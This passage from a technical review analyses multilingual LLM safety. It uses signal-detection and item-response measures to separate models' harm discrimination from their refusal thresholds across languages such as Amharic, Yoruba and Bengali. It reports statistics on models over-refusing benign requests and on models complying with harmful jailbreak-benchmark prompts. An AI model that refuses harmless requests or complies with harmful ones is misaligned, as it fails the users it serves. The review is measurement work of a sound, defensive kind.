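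Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, made this point with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated observers who saw lines of 5 and 7 cm and called a line "long" if it looked longer than 6 cm. Perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails shifted it by 13%. The tails changed c but not d', even though the observers' criterion stayed at 6 cm.

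A shift of 0.78 cm, or 13% of 6 cm, makes the two lines with outward tails look 5.78 and 7.78 cm long on average. The observers then call the long line "long" 93% of the time and the short line "long" 43% of the time, which gives a d' of 1.67 and a c of −0.65. Observers who saw the lines correctly but lowered their criterion to 5.22 cm would give the same answers. Witt and colleagues list published studies in which researchers took a change in c as proof that people had changed their decisions rather than their perception.

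A different kind of measurement can distinguish unrecognised harm from harm that is recognised without a refusal. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023) found that rewards, base rates and the Müller-Lyer illusion all shifted the criterion when people chose between two answers, but only the illusion had an effect when people reproduced what they saw.

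Harm scores could play a similar role for language models, because they measure something closer to the evidence than a refusal does. The lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found suggest that the evidence shifted rather than the threshold. But this is a calibration problem only if the scores of benign prompts fall by the same amount. If the average for harmful prompts falls by one standard deviation and the average for benign prompts does not change, c rises by only 0.5 and d' falls by 1. Aziz and colleagues mainly describe a fall in the scores of harmful prompts, so some of it may be a loss of discrimination. A downward shift also cannot explain why the models refused *more* benign prompts in low-resource languages.

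Whether the evidence of harm or the refusal threshold has shifted affects where a developer should make the repair. If the evidence is weaker only in Amharic, the correction has to apply to Amharic alone, because lowering the threshold for all languages would also increase refusals of benign English prompts.

### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

Aziz and colleagues built such a correction. They trained a simple classifier on activations from prompts in high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 benign examples from the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt as harmful, the system strengthens the harm signal in the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. Otherwise, the system suppresses the signal. The correction does not change the model's weights, and the model's scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

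The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts, averaged over the six low-resource languages and three models, was 34.0 percentage points in the unmodified models and 54.5 after the repair. Two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples, so CAST did no better than leaving the models unchanged. AdaSteer made the models refuse 60% of harmful prompts but also 53% of benign ones.

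This gap depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination, but better-placed thresholds could explain only part of the gain. If the d' of each model's refusals in each language stayed the same and every combination of model and language had the best possible threshold, the average gap would be 43 points. The repair produced a larger gap, so it must have used information in the activations that the refusals did not reflect. This is the best evidence that the models recognised some of the harm without acting on it, at least on prompts like these.

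The repair worked differently in each model. In the table, d' and c come from rates averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Version | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Unrepaired | 28.8% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | High-resource examples only | 55.1% | 16.4% | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Qwen | With target-language examples | 62.7% | 20.2% | 1.16 | 0.26 |
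| Gemma | Unrepaired | 70.3% | 10.1% | 1.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma | High-resource examples only | 84.3% | 8.7% | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| Gemma | With target-language examples | 90.8% | 11.3% | 2.54 | −0.06 |
| Llama | Unrepaired | 32.5% | 5.9% | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Llama | High-resource examples only | 24.3% | 5.2% | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Llama | With target-language examples | 48.0% | 6.5% | 1.46 | 0.78 |

Qwen and Gemma gained most of their discrimination from the high-resource examples alone, and the target-language examples mainly lowered their refusal threshold. Llama got worse with high-resource examples alone and improved only with the target-language examples, which raised both its discrimination and its readiness to refuse.

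Llama's internal signal also seems to vary more from language to language. When Aziz and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one low-resource language and tested it on another, its average F1 score was .91 for Gemma, .79 for Qwen and .63 for Llama. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test set would score .70.

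Many failures remained after the repair, and these also differed by model. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% as benign. Better classification could fix those failures. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but the model answered them even with the harm signal strengthened. Llama's failures divided about equally between the two kinds.

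Qwen in Amharic is the clearest example of harm recognised without a refusal. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but the repaired model refused only 32%. A stronger signal might fix some of these failures. The system added the same amount in every language, although Aziz and colleagues had found that low-resource languages need more. In Yoruba, Qwen still refused nearly half of the benign prompts after the repair.

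They also tested the repair on harmful prompts in five language varieties spoken in Indonesia. Refusals rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. Strengthening the signal for every prompt, without a classifier, produced the highest refusal rates, two to four points above the repair. However, this comparison included no benign prompts, so it did not penalise indiscriminate refusal.

### Harder benign prompts

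The surviving signal may have less to do with harm than it appears to, because PolyRefuse's harmful and benign prompts come from different collections and so also differ in style, subject and length. These differences can survive translation, and a direction learned in English or French could detect them in Amharic.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this possibility in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. They trained linear classifiers on English activations and applied them to translations in nine other languages. They used two sets of prompts. The first combined harmful prompts from one of PolyRefuse's sources with benign prompts from Alpaca. The second was XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts closely resemble each other. A classifier given only the length of each prompt had an AUC of .69 on the first set and .53 on XSTest.

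| Language | Qwen, ordinary benign prompts | Qwen, XSTest | Aya, ordinary benign prompts | Aya, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | .997 | 1.000 | .998 |
| French | 1.000 | .993 | .989 | .995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | .931 | .999 | .980 |
| Telugu | .998 | .791 | .977 | .804 |
| Swahili | .991 | .786 | .983 | .767 |
| Amharic | .977 | .561 | .912 | .547 |

Changing the prompts hardly affects French, but in Qwen it lowers the AUC for Amharic almost to chance, and d' falls from 2.8 to 0.2. No new threshold could make up for that, so Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages.

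Poor translation doesn't seem to explain why AUC fell more in some languages than in others. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many short runs of characters matched the originals. The match was nearly the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but Qwen's AUC fell by .21 in Telugu, .04 in Arabic and .02 in Vietnamese.

Back-translation can miss translation errors, particularly in XSTest, where many safe prompts depend on an English word with two meanings, as in "kill a Python process". If the Telugu translation uses a word that means only taking a life, the sentence no longer clearly asks a harmless question, but translating it back would restore "kill" and give a perfect match. Such errors may be more common in low-resource languages.

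How the models split words into tokens may also contribute to the fall in AUC. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and this splitting statistically accounts for roughly half of the link between a language's resources and its fall in AUC. With only nine languages, it is unclear whether resources or token splitting matters more. Hindi also needs many tokens in Qwen, but its AUC falls little.

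A classifier trained in English can fail in Swahili even if the model distinguishes harmful from benign Swahili prompts in some other way. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained separate classifiers for each of 18 languages, making the benign prompts by replacing the harmful phrase in each harmful prompt. The AUC was at least .85 in all but the lowest-resource languages. It was above .85 in Swahili but approached chance in the later layers in Yoruba and Zulu. Part of the English-trained classifier's drop in performance in Swahili may therefore come from the transfer between languages, whereas in Yoruba the model seems to have trouble recognising harm.

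Aziz and colleagues tested the repair with ordinary benign instructions, and a classifier that relies partly on the style of the prompts would do well on them. It is therefore unknown whether the repaired models would refuse a harmless Amharic question that contains alarming words. The refusal rates come from the same instructions, so the d' of 1.14 may also be higher than it would be on harder prompts.

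### Indic and African languages

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that harm recognition carried over well from English to Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. They paired 100 malicious prompts with closely matched benign ones and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the English harm direction had a cosine of about .90 with the harm directions in these languages. They conclude that the model's missing refusals are not caused by a failure to detect harm.

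The paper's other measurements are consistent with a weaker harm signal in the Indic languages. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, which was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indic languages. If the spread were the same in every language, d' along this direction would be about 60% to 67% of its English value. A harm classifier was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. The model therefore seems to represent harm in much the same way in all six languages, but more strongly in English.

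*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found almost no shared signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to suit local culture. The researchers calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts reappeared in each language. This share equals the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. It was below 10% in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, except for Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. For Sarvam-30B, the same calculation gives 53% to 60%. Local wording made little difference, since the corrected translations and the rewritten prompts gave nearly the same direction within each language.

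The share was negative in several cases. For Amharic in Llama it was −7%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower on the English harm direction than safe ones. Yet Aziz and colleagues found that their harm direction separated harmful from benign Amharic prompts in the same model.

The choice of safe prompts probably explains much of this contradiction. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from different datasets in different languages, such as a collection of translated text for Twi and a safety dataset for English. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore includes differences between datasets, which vary by language and can hide a shared harm signal. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same prompts in every language, so any difference in style between its harmful and benign prompts recurs in each language and can be mistaken for a shared harm signal. Oppong and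 colleagues also warn that the models break Amharic into so many fragments that the activations may be distorted whether or not a prompt is harmful.

The two designs are biased in opposite directions, so the true amount of shared signal in Amharic and Swahili probably lies between their results. A better test would use closely matched harmful and benign prompts written by speakers of each language, and record both the harm score and whether the model refused for each prompt.

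## Ten languages tested on harmful prompts only: what item response theory can separate

MultiJail, an early test of safety across languages, contains only harmful prompts. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, took 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's records of attempts to provoke harmful replies. Native speakers translated all 315 into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. English was the safest of the ten languages at that time. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 0.63% of the prompts in English and 28% in Bengali, while GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 0.95% in English and 13% in Bengali.

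In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts on 16 newer models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested most models at four levels of sampling randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent every prompt ten times to each configuration and collected 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored the replies from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5, given to refusals and to answers too general to act on, counted as safe. By this measure, English was now the least safe language overall.

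Models can give many unsafe replies in a language because they are weak in it, because the whole language is hard for them, or because a few translated prompts are unusual. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

If one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 70% on a hard one, the percentages do not show who knows more. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β, on the same scale, and estimates them together from the full table of answers. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* (Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a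 person of average ability (θ = 0), who has a 94% chance on an item of difficulty −2.72 and a 30% chance on one of difficulty 0.86.

A second version multiplies the difference by α, which has a separate value for each question. The higher α is, the more sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Zhang and colleagues treat a model configuration as the test-taker, a prompt as the question and a safe reply as the correct answer. They add three terms for language:

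P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A model | How safely it replies in English |
| δ | A model in one language | How much more safely it replies there than in English |
| β | A prompt | How hard it is to answer safely in English |
| γ | A language | How much harder prompts in general are in that language |
| τ | A prompt in one language | Any further difficulty peculiar to that pair |
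| α | A prompt | How sharply safe replies increase with θ |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a hypothetical model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = −0.5 and α = 2, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95%. If δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.4 in Swahili, then θ + δ is 0.8 and β + γ + τ is 0.2, so the chance falls to σ(2 × 0.6) = σ(1.2), or 77%. If a better translation removed the difficulty specific to this prompt in Swahili (τ = 0), the chance would be σ(2), or 88%.

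### Why the method needs anchor prompts

The replies alone cannot determine all these terms, because raising γ for Swahili by 0.5 and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.5 would leave each prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts and assumed that their τ was close to zero in every language. Exam boards similarly put the same questions in two versions of an exam to compare their difficulty.

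They first excluded prompts that nearly all or almost none of the replies handled safely. From the rest, they chose as anchors the prompts whose difficulty and α differed least between English and the other languages. In simulations where half of all prompts had a language-specific gap, with a realistic mix of gaps that made prompts harder and easier, 27% of the chosen anchors had a gap, compared with 50% for a random choice. When every gap made the prompt harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had one, which is worse than chance. So if half of the prompts were harder in Swahili for reasons specific to those prompts, the method could mistake this for Swahili being harder in general.

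The choice of reference language also affects τ. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages in place of English. On average, two of these fits shared only about 55 of their 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ.

Anchors do not resolve a similar ambiguity between γ and δ. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ for a given language also leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the assumptions built into the fit can separate the language's general difficulty from the models' average weakness in it.

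### The English reversal

English had the highest share of unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the gap between English and Bengali came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, where 35.4% of replies were unsafe in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, the shares were 10.0% and 6.8%.

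The 22 configurations are not independent, because the same model behaves similarly at different levels of randomness. Counting one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. If all ten languages were equally safe, we would expect English to come last by chance for one or two.

Zhang and colleagues found the reversal again in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a machine-translated test set, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail. But it appeared in eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on MultiJail, so which models show it depends on the prompts.

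Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check for signs of misunderstanding and found them in 2.2% of Grok's replies in the three low-resource languages: 4.0% in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Excluding these replies raised the unsafe share by less than one percentage point in each language. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), by contrast, GPT-4 gave relevant replies in only about 80% of low-resource cases.

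The audit rules out widespread failure to read the language, but not partial misunderstanding. Its instructions were to classify any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that understood half of a Javanese sentence and refused as a precaution would have passed.

Zhang and colleagues also read 300 replies from configurations that were least safe in English. The English replies complied in detail, while the replies in low-resource languages were short refusals. The difference in behaviour therefore seems real, whatever its cause.

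### Prompts that behave differently in one language

A high value of the prompt-specific term τ identifies the prompt and language to check for a bad translation. Calculating d' treats all harmful prompts as draws from one distribution, so a bad translation slightly changes the hit rate but can't be identified from it.

The Bengali version of a prompt about hot-wiring a car had a τ of 8.2, and a native speaker found that it asked how to *warm* a car. The Chinese version of a prompt about drugging someone's drink asked about secretly drinking it. Native speakers rated 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66.

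Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Mistranslation can produce a few of the largest gaps without explaining most of the others. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, one Bengali prompt asks for someone's Social Security number, a US identifier.

Zhang and colleagues report that high values of τ cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. For theft, this depends heavily on one prompt about hot-wiring. Among the 100 highest values, theft has 18 cases and the highest average of any category, 4.02. At least eight of those cases are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, theft averages 2.1, slightly below discrimination at 2.2. Weapons remains somewhat higher, at 2.7.

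Replies were also less consistent in low-resource languages. Over ten runs, more prompts received both safe and unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and the fewest did in English. A prompt is most likely to get mixed replies when the evidence of harm is close to the refusal threshold, so a change in either the evidence or the threshold could increase the number of prompts with mixed replies.

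The fitted model predicts replies well. When Zhang and colleagues held out a random fifth of the results, it predicted them with an AUC of .940, or .888 without τ. When they held out an entire language, the AUC was .875. The best simple alternative scored .701, but none of the alternatives used each prompt's average in the other nine languages, a baseline that might have done much better.

This AUC is the chance that a random safe reply had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a random unsafe reply. Both are replies to harmful prompts, so this is not the AUC that measures discrimination, and even a value of 1 would not show how the models treat benign prompts.

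### One equation with two unknowns

Zhang and colleagues call θ "safety ability", but a model can get a high θ simply by refusing readily. θ estimates the same quantity as the first section's equation for harmful requests, z(H) = d'/2 − c, apart from its logistic scale and its adjustments for individual prompts. Raising d' by 1 therefore increases θ as much as lowering c by 0.5. Distinguishing these two changes would require the false-alarm rate, which can only be measured with benign prompts.

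If two hypothetical models each refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and every prompt has α = 1 and β = 0, then both models have θ = ln(.90/.10) = 2.20.

| | Harmful refused | Benign refused | θ | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 2% | 2.20 | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Model B has less than half of Model A's discrimination, but its much lower threshold compensates on harmful prompts, so no number of additional harmful prompts would reveal the difference. Similarly, in the study of test cues in Indian languages, models refused almost the same share of harmful requests in English and the Indic languages, but four times as many benign requests in the Indic languages.

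The same doubt applies to the English reversal. Zhang and colleagues describe Grok's result as "a genuine ability deficit" because its non-reasoning configurations have the lowest θ, averaging −0.36 against 0.92 for all configurations. But θ comes from the same replies as the unsafe rates, with English as the reference, so a low θ mostly reflects the same fact, that these configurations comply with many harmful prompts in English.

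If every safe reply is counted as a refusal, Grok refused 78.0% of harmful prompts in English and 87.7% in Bengali. The refusal rates for benign prompts below are invented.

| Language and possible case | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 3.10 | 0.78 |
| Bengali, only the threshold differs | 2.6% | 3.10 | 0.39 |
| Bengali, better discrimination | 0.3% | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| Bengali, worse discrimination | 10.0% | 2.44 | 0.06 |

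Grok could thus be better, equally good or worse at telling harmful from benign requests in Bengali. If it is worse, Bengali would look safer even though the model discriminates less well in it.

Language difficulty has the same ambiguity. Jeckeln and colleagues warn that comparisons of item difficulty between groups are invalid when the groups differ in response bias. If a model has a higher refusal threshold in Thai than in English, every harmful Thai prompt will look harder, even if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both languages.

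Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others, and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. A single refusal threshold for all kinds of harm would produce this pattern, but so would a general ability to recognise harm.

Evidence from a study that included benign prompts favours the refusal threshold as the explanation. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted similar item response models to eight English-language benchmarks. Across 134 language models, ability on two sets of harmful prompts correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability to answer the hard benign prompts of OR-Bench. The models that did best on the harmful prompts generally refused more harmless requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the shared factor "refusal strictness".

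If d' and c vary independently across models, the threshold accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation in z(H), where r is the correlation between z(H) and z(FA). Reversing the sign of the correlations above gives an r of about 0.7, so the threshold's share is about 85%. The weaker correlation in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, about 0.3, would give 65%. In either case, a ranking by θ would reflect thresholds more than discrimination. But these figures describe differences between models, and differences between languages within one model could have another cause.

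### The other "discrimination"

Item response theorists call α an item's discrimination, which can be confused with d'. A prompt's α measures how well that prompt separates test-takers with high and low θ, while d' is calculated for a model on a set of requests.

On a prompt with β = 0 and α = 5, two models with θ of −0.5 and 0.5 would reply safely 8% and 92% of the time. On a prompt with β = 0 and α = 0.5, the figures would be 44% and 56%. The first prompt separates the models far better, even if they have the same d' and differ only in their thresholds. In Zhang and colleagues' fit, α averaged 2.72 and ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, but these values don't measure how well any model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

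A harmless prompt could have a high α in this test. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless from their wording. One asks how to *prevent* criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing that prompt is a false alarm, but the scoring counts it as a safe reply. If strict models refused it and others gave answers the judge marked as unsafe, the prompt would appear highly informative about safety.

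### What benign prompts would add

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard item response models do not suit tendencies that can be either too weak or too strong. It proposes giving each task a lower and an upper limit, with success most likely when the tendency falls between them. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the standard one. Readiness to refuse is a tendency of this kind, but a harmful prompt sets no upper limit on it. A model that refused everything would therefore get the highest possible θ on MultiJail.

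Benign prompts would supply the missing limit, and the model could then estimate discrimination and threshold separately:

P(refuse) = σ(α[s × d/2 − c − b])

Here s is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one, and b is the prompt's own effect in that language. The terms d and c are logistic versions of d' and the criterion, with separate values for each model in each language. The general loss of safety that γ and δ now represent would appear as a change in d, a change in c, or both. The method would still need anchors, both harmful and benign, so that a few badly translated benign prompts were not mistaken for a change in discrimination.

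Memory researchers already use a related approach. In *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data*, Güsten, Berron and colleagues (2022) used tests that mixed old and new pictures to estimate each person's ability and response bias together with each item's difficulty. Their model predicted held-out answers better than one with only ability and difficulty. Its ability measure is not d', because the model assumes that people either detect whether a picture is old or new, or guess. But the study shows that one can estimate bias and item difficulty together when the test contains both kinds of item.

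For Grok, reliably distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1.0% in English from one of 2.6% in Bengali would take roughly 1,000 different benign prompts per language. Sending 100 prompts ten times each would not be enough, because a model tends to respond to the same prompt in the same way each time. Harder benign prompts, which models refuse more often, would reduce the number needed.

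## African languages with benign controls: replies that neither refuse nor help

Two studies of African languages each mainly measured one of the two refusal rates. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. All four refused far fewer in Somali, but they seldom gave harmful help instead. Most of their other Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, which the labelling rules class as unclear.

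| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Results on harmful prompts alone do not show why refusals fell. For Aya, even the direction of the change depends on how unclear replies are counted. Its refusal rate drops from 83% to 5% if they count as compliance, but rises to 96% if they count as refusals.

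Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma refused 4% of them, which gives it a d' of about 2.0 in Somali. Aya refused 34% of them but only 5% of the harmful ones. There was no harmless set in English, so we don't know how much discrimination either model lost from English to Somali.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only on harmless prompts, which asked them to complete 4,900 neutral sentence openings about social groups in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. With the log-linear correction, GPT-5.2's z(FA) is about 1.9 lower in Swahili. If only the threshold differed, a model that refused 95% of harmful prompts in English would refuse about 40% in Swahili, but it could still refuse 95% there if its discrimination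 were better in Swahili.

In African languages, refusals of harmful prompts fell in one study and refusals of harmless prompts fell in the other. A higher refusal threshold could explain both results, but they can't be combined to estimate d' or c, because those measures describe one model on one set of prompts and the studies used different models, prompts and languages.

Such a combination can be misleading. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused all 100 harmful Swahili prompts and 68 of 100 benign ones, for a d' of 2.1. Replacing those benign prompts with the neutral sentences would raise d' to 6.3. There was also little sign of a higher refusal threshold on the *TukaBench* prompts in Swahili than in English, where GPT-5.2 refused 99 harmful and 72 benign prompts.

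### Both kinds of prompt in the same languages

TukaBench builds on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar subjects. One harmful request is for a guide to cheating in online exams, and its benign counterpart is for ways to get an edge in them. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into seven African languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as a refusal, as compliance or as a deflection, which neither refuses nor provides what was requested.

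Eight models have results for both kinds of prompt in English and six of the African languages. In the next table, each arrow points from the English rate to the average for those six languages.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Benign deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 93% | 72% → 59% | 12% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% → 89% | 46% → 42% | 16% → 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% → 85% | 52% → 44% | 7% → 16% |
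| GPT-4o | 95% → 76% | 45% → 41% | 13% → 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 72% | 46% → 38% | 13% → 32% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100% → 71% | 48% → 39% | 11% → 32% |
| Grok 3 | 72% → 57% | 32% → 31% | 17% → 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% → 52% | 41% → 24% | 12% → 39% |

Akinode and colleagues describe refusal rates on benign prompts as often near 50%, with no clear divide between English and the African languages. Deflections of these prompts differed more clearly, rising from 13% in English to 28% in the African languages.

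The diagnosis depends on whether these deflections count as refusals. If they don't, the average false-alarm rate falls from 48% to 40%. Refusals of harmful and benign requests both become rarer, as in the first section's language B, where the threshold was higher. If they do, the false-alarm rate rises from 60% to 68% while the hit rate still falls, as in language C, where discrimination was worse.

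The same thing happens in each language separately. The rates below are averages over the eight models.

| Language | Harmful refused | Harmful deflected | Benign refused | Benign deflected | d' and c, deflection as non-refusal | d' and c, deflection as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 2% | 48% | 13% | 1.46, −0.67 | 1.26, −0.89 |
| Swahili | 87% | 4% | 45% | 18% | 1.25, −0.49 | 1.03, −0.83 |
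| Amharic | 81% | 7% | 38% | 31% | 1.19, −0.28 | 0.69, −0.83 |
| Hausa | 76% | 9% | 44% | 24% | 0.86, −0.29 | 0.56, −0.76 |
| Igbo | 74% | 7% | 41% | 24% | 0.88, −0.22 | 0.50, −0.65 |
| Chichewa | 68% | 13% | 37% | 32% | 0.79, −0.07 | 0.38, −0.68 |
| Yoruba | 61% | 15% | 33% | 38% | 0.71, 0.09 | 0.14, −0.63 |

Discrimination (d') is lower and the refusal threshold (c) is higher than in English in all six African languages, whether deflections are coded as refusals or as non-refusals. On a common scale, the rise in c is larger than the fall in d' in every language when deflections are coded as non-refusals, but smaller in every language when they are coded as refusals.

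### One model under each coding

Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba is an extreme case. It refused 20 harmful prompts and deflected 22; it refused 15 benign prompts and deflected 46. In English, it refused 98 harmful prompts and deflected none; it refused 41 benign prompts and deflected 12.

| Deflections count as | Language | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusals | English | .98 | .41 | 2.28 | −0.91 |
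| Non-refusals | Yoruba | .20 | .15 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Refusals | English | .98 | .53 | 1.98 | −1.06 |
| Refusals | Yoruba | .42 | .61 | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| Nothing (left out) | English | .98 | .47 | 2.14 | −0.98 |
| Nothing (left out) | Yoruba | .26 | .28 | −0.06 | 0.62 |

Counting deflections as compliance makes the model look more dangerous in Yoruba than it is, because it appears to answer 80% of harmful prompts but gave harmful help with only 58%. If deflections are counted as refusals instead, the model looks cautious when it is actually confused. The Yoruba criterion ranges from −0.04 to 0.94 depending on this choice.

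Between English and Yoruba, d' falls by 2.1 to 2.5 in all three cases, a large loss of discrimination. Even if deflections count as hits on harmful prompts and as correct replies on benign ones, d' in Yoruba reaches only 0.83. With 100 prompts of each kind, sampling error is about ±0.4, too little to change the conclusion. The loss is also consistent with the weak internal signals of harm that other researchers measured in Yoruba.

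How a deflection should be coded depends on its cause. If the model complied but produced a useless answer, the deflection is a non-refusal. If the model could not interpret the prompt, the reply contains no information about its refusal threshold and should be excluded. An evasive answer may be an indirect refusal, but TukaBench's judge instructions group evasive, irrelevant and incomplete replies together as deflections. Some deflections clearly have nothing to do with language, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful prompts in English.

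In a further TukaBench experiment, Akinode and colleagues rewrote a set of harmful prompts as a mixture of English and an African language. The results suggest how models might have responded had they understood the original prompts. For GPT-5.2, deflections fell by 5 percentage points on average and harmful compliance also fell slightly, so refusals rose by more than 7 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, deflections fell by 51 points, while harmful compliance rose by 24 and refusals by 27. Gemini's deflections had therefore taken the place of harmful compliance and refusals in roughly equal numbers, so it would have been wrong to code them all as either one. However, the English words may also have made the harm easier to recognise, and deflections became more common in two other models.

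### Errors in the labels

Three native speakers also assigned one of the three labels to each of 1,500 replies to harmful prompts. GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Native speakers classed 18% of GPT-5.2's Amharic replies as refusals and 54% as deflections, whereas GPT-4.1 had classed at least 57% of GPT-5.2's Amharic replies as refusals on each of TukaBench's three harmful sets. The human sample covered only 50 prompts per language, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Amharic hit rate in the table is much too high.

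Nobody checked the labels for benign prompts in this way, and they may be unreliable. Akinode and colleagues' published judge instructions describe every request as harmful and include no label for a helpful answer to a harmless question. If the team used these instructions on the benign set, GPT-4.1 may have labelled some good answers as refusals or deflections. That would help explain why strong models appear to deflect more than a tenth of benign prompts in English. It would also inflate the false-alarm rates and lower d' in every language, though not necessarily by the same amount.

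### What "not harmful" can mean

Some evaluations count every harmless reply to a harmful prompt as a success. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined what such replies contain. They gave models harmful requests and the address of a web page that would help fulfil them, and let the models choose whether to fetch it. In one condition, they translated the page and required the model to answer in that language. An automated judge then sorted a sample of the harmless answers.

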